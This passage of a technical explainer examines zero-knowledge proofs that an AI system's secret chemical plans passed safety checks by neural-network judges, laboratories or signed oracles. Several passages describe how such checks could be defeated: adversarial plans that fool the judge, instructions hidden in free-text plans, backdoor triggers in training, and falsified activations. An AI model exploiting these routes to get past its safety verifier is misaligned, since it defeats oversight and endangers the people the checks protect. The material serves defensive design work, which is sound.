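Zero knowledge does not prevent this. *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) explains that an auditor should not be able to gradually learn the whole secret by running a protocol many times. That protects the company when the statement stays the same, since the hundredth proof that the pause is under 512 seconds reveals no more than the first. *PoCoFL* (2026), a paper on training AI models across several data holders, uses a stronger definition that covers many statements, each of which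 can depend on earlier proofs. Even then, the proofs reveal only that the statements are true, but the auditor learns a new fact from each new statement and can accumulate these facts.

This could happen even with a well-meaning regulator, which might tighten the rules after every accident and ask for new proofs about the same 1,000 plans. If 40 failed a new limit of 256 seconds, outsiders would learn which 40 numbered plans probably contained longer pauses. The company could limit the damage by agreeing on all the rules before it publishes its commitments and by generating a new set whenever the rules change. Berrang and colleagues also warn that the time it takes to produce a certificate can depend on the secret, so the company should not let outsiders see how long each plan took.

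### Probabilities and continuous quantities

The method can prove that something never happens or always eventually happens, but it can't yet prove a limit on a probability. The company could not use it to show that the vessel overheats in fewer than one run in a million. It would have to prove that the vessel never overheats, even if the pump may fail at any moment, and some acceptable plans would not meet that standard. The method therefore can't yet prove the probabilistic guarantees in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues.

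Temperature and concentration are also continuous, whereas the symbolic scheme needs whole numbers. Berrang and colleagues expect that their approach could in principle extend to probabilities and physical systems, but continuous quantities would require more general cryptographic methods, which they leave to future work. Shen and colleagues likewise suggest that their method of checking secret circuits could be applied to software and physical systems in the future.

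Until then, the company could measure temperature in whole tenths of a degree and add a safety margin to the specification to cover rounding. Reaction rates are harder because a linear command can't multiply two concentrations. The company could divide each concentration into ten bands and use a cautious straight-line estimate for each combination, but this would turn one command into 100 and create about 100 times as many obligations.

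## When the safety verifier is a neural network

For some reactions, the company may have no equations to simplify. Its world model might instead be a neural network trained on laboratory records to predict heat and by-products. Or a rule may be too vague to formalise, such as "the product must not be easy to turn into a poison", and the company may ask a language model to read each plan and answer "accept" or "reject". In both cases, the company has to prove in zero knowledge what a neural network calculated.

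This is necessary only if the network's answer counts as evidence. A network that merely suggests safety certificates can stay out of the proof.

Research on zero-knowledge machine learning usually starts from a different problem. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula et al., 2026) describes a customer who wants to know that an answer came from the advertised model and not a cheaper one. The question and the answer are public, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are secret. In the chemical company's case, the weights can be public, but the plan is secret and the answer has to be "accept". The same methods can cover this case. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) presents a system in which the prover can keep the input secret and give the auditor only a commitment to it. The company would also have to show that this input is the same plan it committed to before the draw.

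If a language model is the judge, the claim must fix everything else that affects its answer. That includes the instructions it receives with each plan and the rule for picking each word, since language models often pick words at random. Otherwise, the company could rerun the judge on a borderline plan until it accepted. Plans should also follow a strict format of reagents, quantities and steps, because a plan in free text could contain an instruction to accept it that no outsider would see.

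### How to prove what a network calculated

Each layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers, called activations, by a matrix of weights and passes the results through a nonlinear function. The company first commits to the weights, which it needs to do only once because all 1,000 plans go through the same network. It then uses different methods to prove that it computed the matrix products and the nonlinear functions correctly.

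#### Matrix products

The sumcheck protocol is the usual method for matrix products. Suppose the activation matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The company claims that the product C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

1. The auditor picks two random numbers, say r = 2 and s = 3, and uses them to blend C into a single number. Blending the rows with weights 1 − r = −1 and r = 2 gives (67, 78). Blending those two entries with weights 1 − s = −2 and s = 3 gives 100.
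2. Blending the rows of A in the same way gives (5, 6), and blending the columns of B gives (8, 10). If C is right, then 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 must equal 100.
3. The company writes each pair as a straight line. The line 5 + k passes through 5 and 6 at k = 0 and k = 1, and 8 + 2k passes through 8 and 10. It sends the auditor their product, g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k². The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
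4. The auditor picks a random k, say 4, and works out that g(4) = 144. The company then uses its commitments to show that the two lines are at 9 and 16 there, and 9 × 16 is indeed 144.

If the company had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the last entry of C, the blended number would have been 106, and the company would have needed a false g whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 43 + 18k + 2k². At k = 4, this false g equals 147 instead of 144. As with the polynomials for logical clauses, a random point almost always reveals a false claim when the prime is large.

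The protocol saves no computation on a matrix this small. But multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, whereas the proof mainly requires passes over the 17 million entries of each matrix. At that size, the sum has 4,096 terms instead of two, and the protocol halves the number of terms 12 times, using a new random number each time.

In step 4, the company had to show a value from A. In a real network, A is usually the output of the previous layer, so the company proves that value with another sumcheck. It works backwards until it reaches the plan and the weights, which it has already committed to. Cryptographers call this chain the GKR protocol. Numbers such as 9 and 144 would reveal something about the plan, so a zero-knowledge version hides them with random masks.

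#### Nonlinear functions

Functions such as square roots and exponentials are awkward to write as polynomials. The company can instead publish a table of inputs and outputs and prove that every pair the network used appears in the table. Wang uses tables with 65,536 entries, one for each 16-bit number.

Suppose each pair has a code number, the table contains the codes 3, 5 and 8, and the network used 5, 5 and 8. A method called LogUp compares two sums:

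1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 8) = 0/(X − 3) + 2/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 8)

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, with a count as its numerator. If the network had used a false pair with code 6, the left side would contain 1/(X − 6), and no choice of counts on the right could match it. The auditor tests the equation at a random X. The company's work grows with both the number of uses and the size of the table.

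### Current costs

Proving that a neural network produced an answer takes far longer than calculating the answer. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presents a system that does this for language models without revealing their weights. Sanjaya and colleagues ran it with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving them took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long.

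Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why the gap is so large. AI chips multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, and the prover has to commit to much of this data. Their survey lists DeepProve, a leading system that proves a whole generated text at once, at 86 to 174 tokens a minute.

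*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) tested an older system, zkLLM, on a consumer graphics card. One proof for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, took 388.3 seconds.

The table gives some of these results, with the time for 1,000 plans on one machine. The DeepProve rows assume that a plan and its verdict take 500 tokens. The rows differ in hardware, length of text and security settings, so they do not show which system is fastest.

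| System and model | Source | Machine | One proof | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, GPT-2, 64 tokens | Sanjaya and colleagues | 192 cores, 755 GB of memory | 148 s | 41 hours |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 (124 million weights) | Xia and colleagues | Server without graphics cards | 2.9 min | 2 days |
| DeepProve, Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | Xia and colleagues | Server without graphics cards | 5.8 min | 4 days |
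| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | Anchuri and colleagues | RTX 3090 graphics card | 388 s | 4.5 days |
| zkLLM, 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues | A100 graphics card | 803 s | 9.3 days |
| NanoZK, GPT-2 | Wang | Graphics card (projection) | About 14 min | About 10 days |

Wang measured complete layers only up to a sixth of GPT-2's width, on a processor with 64 GB of memory, and estimated the rest.

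Proving speed can vary widely with text length, even for one system running one model. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) used DeepProve to prove GPT-2's processing of 16 tokens. The proof took about 104 seconds, or nine tokens a minute. Doubling the length to 32 tokens raised the time to only 126 seconds, so the longer text took much less time per token.

The newest systems are reportedly faster, but neither of the two below would yet serve the company. *Sable* (2026) reports 92 seconds for a proof covering about 4,000 tokens on a graphics card, after a one-off preparation of about 24 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 plans would take about 26 hours. But it has no zero-knowledge mode yet, so the proofs could leak information about the plans. A company called Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over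 inference*, nobody outside Attestable could rerun its benchmarks as of 12 August, and it had not said which proof system it used.

#### Memory and model size

The company could spread the 1,000 proofs over many machines, but each machine would need a lot of memory. In the tests by Sanjaya and colleagues, zkGPT's peak memory rose from 240.5 GB for 64 tokens to 532.4 GB for 256 tokens. If it kept rising at that rate, a 500-token recipe would need about 900 GB, more than their machine had.

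zkComposer splits the network into groups of layers and proves each group separately. Each group's output is the next group's input, and the proofs for both groups use the same commitment to those activations, so the company cannot change them in between. Making the proofs one at a time cut peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. Making them in parallel, and also splitting the text, cut proving time by a factor of up to 6.84.

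A judge that knows chemistry would need to be much larger than GPT-2, but proving time may grow more slowly than model size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for auditing how well a model was trained, proves the main operations of a model on 512 tokens. When the number of weights rose 104-fold, to 13 billion, the proving time rose only 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds. However, Xia and colleagues could not get DeepProve to run a model with 7 billion weights in any configuration they tried.

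The form of the verdict also affects how long the proof takes. A judge that reads the plan and gives a one-word answer needs only one pass through the network. If it first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the company has to prove those too. At DeepProve's rates, this would add 8 to 16 days for the whole set.

A learned world model could be much smaller than a language model, but the company would have to run it at every step of every recipe. For 1,000 recipes of 50 steps each, that is 50,000 predictions. One of the simpler parts of a GPT-2 layer takes 6.3 seconds to prove in Wang's system. If the whole world model were no bigger than that part, proving all 50,000 predictions would take about 88 hours.

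### The proof covers a rounded copy of the network

Networks normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so developers first convert the network's numbers to whole numbers, which is called quantization. Suppose the largest weight in a matrix is 1.27 and the developers allow 8 bits per weight. They might use steps of 0.01, so that 127 stands for 1.27. A weight of 0.337 then becomes 34, which stands for 0.34.

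The small changes from rounding can alter a verdict. Suppose the network gives each plan a danger score, and the company accepts plans that score below 0.5. The original network might give a plan 0.503 and the rounded copy 0.498. The proof that the copy accepted the plan would be valid, although the original would have rejected it.

Proving the original floating-point arithmetic would avoid this problem, but it is far too slow. Yoon and colleagues estimated the proving time for the main matrix products in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. For a single token, floating-point proofs would take about 34 hours, compared with 95 seconds for whole-number proofs. For all 48 layers, the times would be about 67 days and 76 minutes.

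#### How much precision the proof needs

Yoon and colleagues measured how rounding affects the perplexity of nine language models. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Rounding the weights to 8 bits raised perplexity by at most about 20%, but rounding the activations to 8 bits raised it more than tenfold for most models.

Precision barely affected how long a GPT-2 proof took. A proof took 104 seconds with 16-bit weights and activations, 103 seconds with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and 106 seconds with 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The number of bits has little effect as long as the results stay below the proof system's prime, because the proof contains the same number of operations at each precision.

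The size of the lookup tables matters more:

| Lookup tables | GPT-2's perplexity, compared with exact functions | Time for one proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits (256 entries) | About 1,900 times worse | About 104 s |
| 12 bits (4,096 entries) | 1% worse | Not measured |
| 16 bits (65,536 entries) | No change | About 104 s |
| 24 bits (17 million entries) | Not measured | 266 s |

Yoon and colleagues changed all the tables for the perplexity tests, but only two of them for the timings.

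Tables that work for GPT-2 can ruin a larger model. With 16-bit tables, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B became more than 1,100 times worse. The main cause was the table for the inverse square root, which the network uses to keep its activations at a steady size. In a similar model, the inputs to this table ranged from 0 to about 65,000, so the entries were about one unit apart, and 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. Enlarging only this kind of table to 24 bits brought four large models back to within about 0.2% of their normal perplexity. These tests simulated the rounding without producing proofs, because full proofs of the largest models needed too much memory.

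Wang reports that 16-bit tables changed perplexity by less than 0.0001 in three models with up to 1.1 billion weights. Yoon and colleagues' GPT-2 results are consistent with this, but they found that a Llama model with 1.1 billion weights became three times worse. A table's range matters as well as its size, so the company would have to test the exact tables that its proof uses.

Perplexity is also an average over a large amount of text, but the company needs the right answer on particular plans. The safest course is probably to make the rounded copy the official safety verifier and to test that copy on recipes known to be safe or dangerous. The proof would then cover exactly the network that the regulator approved.

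### Checking only a sample of the calculation

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster check that proves only a small part of the calculation. The company runs the network, puts every activation into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The auditor then picks a random path back through the network:

1. The auditor picks one number in the network's output.
2. The company opens that number, the activations in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
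3. The auditor recalculates the number from these values and checks that it matches.
4. The auditor picks one of the activations just opened and repeats the check, until the path reaches the input.

With Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, while the full zkLLM proof took about 67,000 times as long on the same machine. The auditor's check took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds. However, the proof for this method was about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, so proofs for 1,000 plans would take up about 3.4 GB.

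#### What the sampled check assumes

The method relies on the idea that two networks with different answers also differ in many of their activations. Anchuri and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B and its chat version, and the activations differed along every path they examined. They also tried to forge activations that would fit the wrong answer, but none of about 3.5 million paths through the forgeries came close to passing.

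Checking random paths works well against a company that secretly runs a different network, but a more careful company could change very little. If it falsifies one of a layer's 4,096 activations, a random path has at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. An auditor would need to check about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching it.

Anchuri and colleagues seem too optimistic in suggesting that their guarantee extends to any kind of cheating if the network gives only a yes-or-no answer, as a safety judge would. A company that can commit to any activations it likes might raise one value in the last hidden layer until "reject" becomes "accept", and the limit of 1 in 4,096 would still apply.

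#### Whether the openings would expose a plan

The company could not use this method for secret plans, because it reveals the activations to the auditor. Each path ends at the input, which is the plan. In a language model, the input is a series of lists of numbers that stand for words, and anyone with the public weights could match each list to its word. A single path would probably reveal at least one word, and the other activations could give clues about the rest. With 2,800 paths, the auditor could probably read the whole plan.

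Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge. They suggest the prover could instead give a zero-knowledge proof that the values on the path are consistent with each other, which should still be much faster than proving the whole network. Nobody appears to have built this version.

#### Sampling whole layers

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a compromise in which the prover commits to the activations at the boundaries between parts of the network, then proves a random selection of the parts in full. The tests used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, and a text of at most eight tokens. Proving all 47 parts took 1,256 seconds. Proving seven of them (five chosen at random and two that the auditor always checks) took 277 seconds.

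If the company falsified one of the other 45 parts, the five random checks would find it with a probability of 5/45, or about 11%. That is low for a single plan, but the draw makes cheating on a few plans nearly useless. With one falsified verdict among 1,000 plans, the chance that the laboratory uses that plan is 0.1%. To raise that chance to 10%, the company would need to falsify 100 verdicts, and the chance that the checks missed all of them would be about 1 in 130,000. With one path per plan under the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the chance of escaping detection could be nearly 98%.

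The company could therefore give sampled proofs for all 1,000 plans before the draw and a full proof for the chosen plan afterwards. At the TinyLlama rates, this would take about 77 hours, compared with 349 hours for full proofs of all the plans. Auditors would have to treat a missing full proof as a violation and not allow a redraw. They would also have to choose which parts to check at random after the company had published its commitments, because if the company knew the choice beforehand, it could cheat in the other parts. The sampled proofs would need to be zero-knowledge to keep the plans secret.

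### A correct proof of a wrong verdict

Even a full proof shows only that a particular network output "accept". Suppose one in ten of the AI system's proposals is dangerous, and the network correctly classifies 95% of safe plans and 95% of dangerous ones. Of every 1,000 proposals, it would accept 855 safe ones and five dangerous ones. A set of 1,000 accepted plans would then contain about six dangerous ones, each with a valid proof.

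The real number could be much higher, because the AI system may be looking for plans that the network accepts. If the weights are public, it can test millions of variations and keep those that pass, including dangerous plans that fool the network, known as adversarial examples. It could also exploit rounding errors, a risk that Anchuri and colleagues warn of in their own method. Drawing a plan at random offers little protection if most plans in the set are dangerous ones that fool the network.

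The company could also train the network to accept any recipe that contains some harmless-looking detail, such as a stirring time of 417 seconds. Wang states that the proof does not cover adversarial examples or tampering with training data.

It would help if someone other than the company trained the network, and if the AI system that writes the plans had no access to it. The company could still use equations and logic for everything they can express, such as the temperature limit, so that a plan has to pass those checks as well as the network's check. These precautions would not show how often the network is wrong about new recipes. To find that out, someone has to compare its outputs with expert judgement or laboratory results.

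## When the safety verifier asks a person or a laboratory

The safety verifier could ask experts and laboratories instead of relying on a neural network's prediction. It might ask a toxicologist whether a leak of the product would endanger the neighbours, or a laboratory whether a sample kills living cells. Nobody can write a toxicologist's judgement or the response of living cells as constraints, so the company can't prove these answers the way it proves a calculation.

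In computer science, an oracle is an outside source that answers a program's questions without giving the program access to the process that produces the answers. A computation that uses these answers is called oracle-aided. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved that no method works for every oracle-aided computation if it must let a prover demonstrate the result while keeping the computation's data secret.

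One of their examples is close to the chemical company's situation. An AI system has designed a drug molecule, and a prospective partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties. Checking them requires an assay, a laboratory experiment that measures something such as toxicity. The partner would need a sample to run its own assay, but anyone with a sample can analyse it to find the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret. Without its own assay, the partner has to trust the result the seller reports.

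The chemical company could prove in zero knowledge that its safety verifier would accept plan 417 given the laboratory answer "not toxic". The proof would not show that any laboratory gave this answer.

### The impossibility theorem

Chiesa and colleagues prove their result for a random oracle, which answers each new question at random and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. They show that for at least one computation that uses such an oracle, no protocol can be complete and sound while keeping the prover's data secret.

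The result is strong because Chiesa and colleagues require very little of the protocol. The prover and the auditor may both take much longer than the computation, provided that their time grows only polynomially. The protocol has to resist only cheats with limited computing power. It also needs only to be witness hiding, not zero-knowledge, so the auditor may learn some facts about the secret, but not enough to recover all of it or to find another secret that would pass the same check.

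#### A table of test results

The proof uses a table. Suppose every possible product has a code of m bits and goes through m tests. The table has one row for each of the 2<sup>m</sup> codes and one column for each test, and each entry is 0 for a pass or 1 for a fail. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the code of that row is the secret.

With m = 2, the table might look like this:

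| Product code | Real results | Results the cheating prover uses |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 01 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 1 | **0, 0** |
| 11 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

No product passes both tests. The cheating prover picks a row at random, in this case 10, and runs the honest prover's program with false results for that row. The program then produces the same messages it would produce if product 10 had passed.

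The claim is false, so the auditor has to reject it. If the false results were real, the claim would be true and the auditor would have to accept it. The prover's messages and all the results outside row 10 are the same in both cases, so the auditor can tell the cases apart only by asking the oracle about row 10.

An auditor who can catch this cheat must therefore also ask about row 10 when the prover is honest and product 10 has passed. To ask, the auditor has to know the code 10, which is the secret.

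The auditor could ask for all eight results in a table this small. A table with 100-bit codes has about 10<sup>30</sup> rows, and an auditor will almost certainly never guess the right one. So an auditor who asks about the right row must have learned its code from the prover's messages.

Chiesa and colleagues also quantify the conflict. For large tables, the auditor's chances of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one, and being able to recover the secret must add up to more than 36%. If the auditor almost never makes either error, the protocol must therefore reveal the secret at least about 36% of the time. The calculation counts only tables with exactly one all-zero row, which make up about 37% of random tables, so such a protocol would reveal the secret for nearly all of those tables.

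Publishing a commitment beforehand does not appear to help. A cheating prover can commit to row 10 as easily as an honest one, and the auditor still can't check the results without asking about that row.

### Why a debate would not keep the secret

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Debate can make checking much faster, because an honest opponent can point to the one false answer in a long calculation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that this works only if one of the two systems is truthful and both are equally capable.

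Adding an opponent does not solve the secrecy problem. If both debaters know the secret plan, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the prover knows it, the judge could run the honest opponent's program itself, making the two a single auditor. Any debate that kept the plan secret would then give a single-prover protocol that also kept it secret, which the theorem rules out.

This argument assumes the honest opponent's program runs in a reasonable time, so it doesn't cover debates where the opponent needs extreme computing power. Chiesa and colleagues say they used AI tools to draft the proofs for debate and for the remedy described below, then revised and checked the drafts. They wrote the main impossibility proof themselves.

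### Checks that the theorem does not rule out

The theorem does not apply to checks that are ordinary computations, which the safety verifier can do without asking anyone. The temperature simulations, logical refutations and neural networks in earlier sections are all checks of this kind.

The company may be able to turn some laboratory questions into ordinary computations. Suppose its recipes use only 50 publicly listed ingredients, and the question is which pairs react dangerously. A laboratory could test all 1,225 pairs in advance and publish the results in a table. The safety verifier would then look up each pair in a recipe, and the company could prove in zero knowledge that the lookups were correct. This would not work for tests on a secret product.

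#### Oracles with more structure

The theorem also does not rule out methods designed for particular oracles. A random oracle's answer to one question gives no information about its other answers, but the results of real tests often follow patterns. For example, similar molecules tend to have similar effects. However, nobody appears to have shown that this kind of similarity is enough to hide a plan.

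Chen and colleagues study oracles whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial. They show that an auditor can then check a computation by asking the oracle only one question. They aim to save the auditor work, but the same structure could also help hide the question.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers and the company's secret question is 5. The company could hide it as follows:

1. The company picks a random number, say 3, and considers the questions 5 + 3t for different values of t. The answers follow the formula 25 + 30t + 9t².
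2. It commits to the 5, the 3 and the formula.
3. The auditor picks a random value of t other than zero, say 2. The company reveals the question 11 and the answer 121, and proves in zero knowledge that both match its commitments.
4. The auditor asks the oracle about 11 and confirms that the answer is 121.

If the company lied about the answer to 5, its formula would be wrong, and a wrong formula of this degree can match the true answers for at most two values of t. In arithmetic with remainders, nobody can learn anything about the 5 from the 11, because the company could have picked any number in place of the 3.

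Chen and colleagues note that a standard method converts any database into a polynomial of this kind. A similar trick might therefore hide which compound the company looks up in a toxicity database, if the operator agreed to answer questions in this form. The trick would not help with an assay, because a laboratory can't test an arithmetical mixture of a secret molecule and a random one.

#### Why spot checks do not help

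Other research offers an easier way to check oracle-aided computations that are robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgement more robust by asking several people and taking the majority view. The auditor then needs to check only a few of the answers.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for cases where the auditor controls the computer the prover runs on and can return the prover to an earlier state. In tests, the auditor typically asked about 76 questions to check computations that involved up to 67 million questions.

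However, spot checks would expose the company's plans. As Chiesa and colleagues point out, a question about whether a molecule binds to a target contains the molecule's whole structure. A small sample would also probably miss a single false test result, which is enough to invalidate the claim that all 1,000 plans passed.

### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues address this problem by having the oracle sign its answers. In a digital signature scheme, the signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only the signer can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. For each question q, the laboratory returns its answer a and a signature on the pair (q, a).

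The company could convince the auditor by handing over every question, answer and signature, but the questions would reveal the plans. It therefore keeps this record secret and proves in zero knowledge that:

- the safety verifier accepts the plan when it receives the recorded answers to its questions;
- every recorded answer has a valid signature from the laboratory.

Checking a signature is an ordinary computation, so the company can translate it into constraints. In the statement for the candidate set, the signed answers become part of each plan's secret safety certificate w<sub>i</sub>, and the safety verifier's program V also checks the signatures against the laboratory's public key. The auditor needs that public key but doesn't have to ask the laboratory about any plan.

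Suppose the product of plan 417 is toxic and the laboratory has signed that result. To prove the plan passed, the company would need a signature on "417, not toxic", which the laboratory never issued. Because the method uses a proof of knowledge, the company would have to forge that signature to prove the false claim.

The same method works for human judgement. In another example from Chiesa and colleagues, an AI system uses an employee's medical records to assess whether the employee is fit to work at heights. A physician answers questions about the records and signs the answers. The employer can then check the conclusion without seeing the records.

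#### How practical the method is

The method relies only on the kind of hash function that makes commitments binding. The auditor's work grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. As written, the protocol takes 2λ + 1 rounds, where λ sets the security level, so λ = 128 would mean 257 rounds. Chiesa and colleagues designed it to show that the idea works, and they expect a modern hash-based proof system to make it efficient. They report no running times.

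In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) independently developed a method that also uses signed answers. It produces a short proof that anyone can check without contacting the oracle, so the company's neighbours would not have to take part in a live session. The prover can also extend the proof after each new step without going back over the earlier ones, which would suit a company whose test results arrive over several weeks.

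Their method is designed for short proofs rather than secrecy, so the company would still need to add zero knowledge. Goldwasser and Kalai also have a version for unsigned answers, but it works only for robust computations, and only an auditor with a secret key can check the proofs.

### What the signer learns

The signer sees every question, so a laboratory or reviewer that signs answers for the chemical company learns the hazardous plans, much as an inspector would. Chiesa and colleagues state that the signer must sign only correct answers and keep both the signing key and the questions private. A dishonest laboratory could pass a toxic product, and the resulting proof would still be valid.

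The company could divide the plans among ten laboratories, so that a leak at one would expose only 100 of them. But more people would then handle dangerous information, making a leak somewhere more likely. Secure hardware could answer and sign the questions without showing them to anyone if the oracle is a database or an AI model, but not if it is a person or a physical experiment.

Real tests, unlike the oracle in the theory, can also give different answers to the same question. Suppose a toxic product passes an assay by mistake 5% of the time. A company that could repeat the test 20 times and keep the best result would have a 64% chance of at least one signed pass. The laboratory should therefore sign only one result for each plan, or sign a full list of the tests it ran on that plan. The same applies to human reviewers, who might change their minds if the company asked often enough.

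All this testing has to happen before the draw. If a toxicologist needs half an hour for each of the 1,000 plans, the reviews will take 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. For some checks, the reviews would cost more than the cryptography.

A signature on a test result also needs a reliable link to the plan. If the company sends in a tube of water labelled "417", the laboratory can truthfully sign that the contents are not toxic. The laboratory could prevent this by making the product itself from the recipe and including the recipe in the question that it signs.

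### Correct proofs about false facts

The world model can also receive false facts. Suppose a recipe starts at 40 °C and uses a secret ingredient whose reaction raises the temperature by 50 °C. The company enters half the true heat, so the world model predicts a peak of 65 °C instead of 90 °C. Every equation holds and the proof is valid, but the real vessel exceeds its limit of 80 °C.

A proof can show that a committed value meets a rule, but not that the value matches the original record or measurement. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit on such systems than the resources the proofs require.

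The paper describes a working system in which AI agents prove facts about private data to each other instead of sending the data. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order does not exceed $10 million, without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. If the order were for $12.5 million, an honest agent could not produce a proof, but a dishonest agent could commit to $7.35 million and prove that this false amount was within the limit.

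#### Cost of the proofs

Gopalakrishna reports that such a proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check on one virtual processor. The proof is 608 bytes long and uses Bulletproofs, the range-proof method also used in the work on secret controllers. The system rejected altered proofs and old proofs that an attacker tried to reuse for a different order.

Proving that each of the 1,000 plans meets one such limit would take about six seconds, and verifying the proofs would take about one second. The true times may be nearly twice as long, because each limit needs two range proofs and the detailed results appear to give the time for only one. One proof shows that the amount is not negative, and the other shows that it does not exceed the limit.

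Combining proofs saves space and checking time. For 16 numbers of 64 bits each, a combined proof took up 928 bytes instead of 10,752, and checking it took 13.7 milliseconds instead of 28.5. Producing it took about 173 milliseconds.

These proofs need little computation because they only compare a number with a limit. They cannot replace a full simulation of a recipe, and Gopalakrishna notes that they cannot handle questions of judgement, such as whether a message is appropriate for a client.

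#### Linking a value to its source

The gap is narrower if the source of the data takes part. Gopalakrishna prefers to run the proving software next to the original database and have the database sign the commitment. Similarly, the chemical company could apply the signed-oracle idea by using an instrument that signs its own measurements as the oracle.

The paper also proposes using an enclave, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement about which program it is running. This statement, called an attestation, contains a hash that covers the commitment, and the proof depends on a hash of the attestation, so nobody can swap either one for another. Gopalakrishna tested this design with a mock authority in place of real hardware. The test shows that the steps work together, but not that the system would be secure.

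Even with real hardware, the attestation would show only which program made the commitment, not whether the program received true data. In the enclaves Gopalakrishna discusses, all data arrives through a host computer that the prover may control. The program would need an encrypted connection directly to the source, so that the host could delay the data but not read or change it.

The source can still be wrong. A badly calibrated thermometer can sign a false temperature, and someone can put a working thermometer in the wrong vessel. The company could ask two independent laboratories to measure the heat of each reaction and have the safety verifier use the higher figure. If one laboratory made an error or lied, the plan still couldn't look safer than the other's measurement allows, but both laboratories would learn the secret ingredient.

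## Proving that the chosen plan matches the random draw

Once all 1,000 plans have passed, the company still has to show that the plan the laboratory uses was chosen at random. In 2011 the US State Department ran a lottery with millions of entries and found afterwards that the selection had been almost entirely non-random.

### The 2012 visa lottery

The Diversity Visa lottery lets people from countries with low immigration to the United States apply for permanent residence. Each year the State Department selects about 100,000 winners, who can apply for one of 50,000 visas. Its regulations require it to number the entries, put the numbers in random order, and select winners from the top of that order.

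For the 2012 fiscal year, a new program was supposed to do the reordering, but "it didn't randomize", according to *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in a case brought by some of the winners. The program took entries almost exactly in the order they arrived, so 98% of the winners had applied on the first two days of a thirty-day period. The other 2% won because the database left gaps on its hard drives at busy moments and filled them with later entries.

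In the earlier ruling, *Smirnov v. Clinton*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia says that 22,316 people learned they had won before the department closed the website. Public comments had alerted the department to the error. Both courts allowed the department to cancel the results and draw again. The district court puts the number of entries at over 19 million, but the appeals court puts it at almost 15 million.

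Geisel (2011) reported on the failure for the department's inspector general in *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process*. The department had replaced a commercial program that had worked for years. The new program's developers tested only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct, and a list in order of arrival passes both tests.

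Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, explain how the department could prove that it had run a fair lottery without publishing the entries. Applicants want privacy, and winners may face reprisals from people who suspect that they won by secretly helping the United States. Under the proposal, the department would:

1. Publish a commitment to its software long before the lottery, and a commitment to all the entries.
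2. Obtain a random starting value, called a seed, that no single party controls. It could combine a secret value that it committed to earlier with random numbers from outside organisations or from the applicants.
3. Announce the winners with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed entries, produces that result.

Kroll and colleagues add that nobody could rerun the existing software, because it apparently takes random numbers from the computer's operating system. They cite the inspector general's report for this, but the report does not mention it.

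The zero-knowledge proof alone would not have caught the 2012 error. The department could have committed to the faulty program, run it faithfully and proved that it produced the announced winners. Kroll and colleagues therefore want an oversight body to check that the committed software follows the law.

The chemical company can avoid this problem by publishing its one-line rule for the draw. But a faulty draw would be harder to notice from the result than it was in the visa draw, where thousands of winners could compare their application dates. The company draws only one plan, and there is no pattern to see in a single number.

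### From the commitment to the index

The company's draw has five steps:

1. The company publishes the Merkle root R of its 1,000 commitments and names the future random value it will use.
2. It publishes the proof that every plan passed.
3. It waits for the random value B.
4. Anyone computes the index of the chosen plan from R and B.
5. The company makes a fresh commitment and proves that it holds the plan at that index.

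Step 2 has to come before step 3, so that the company can't withhold the proof after an unwelcome draw.

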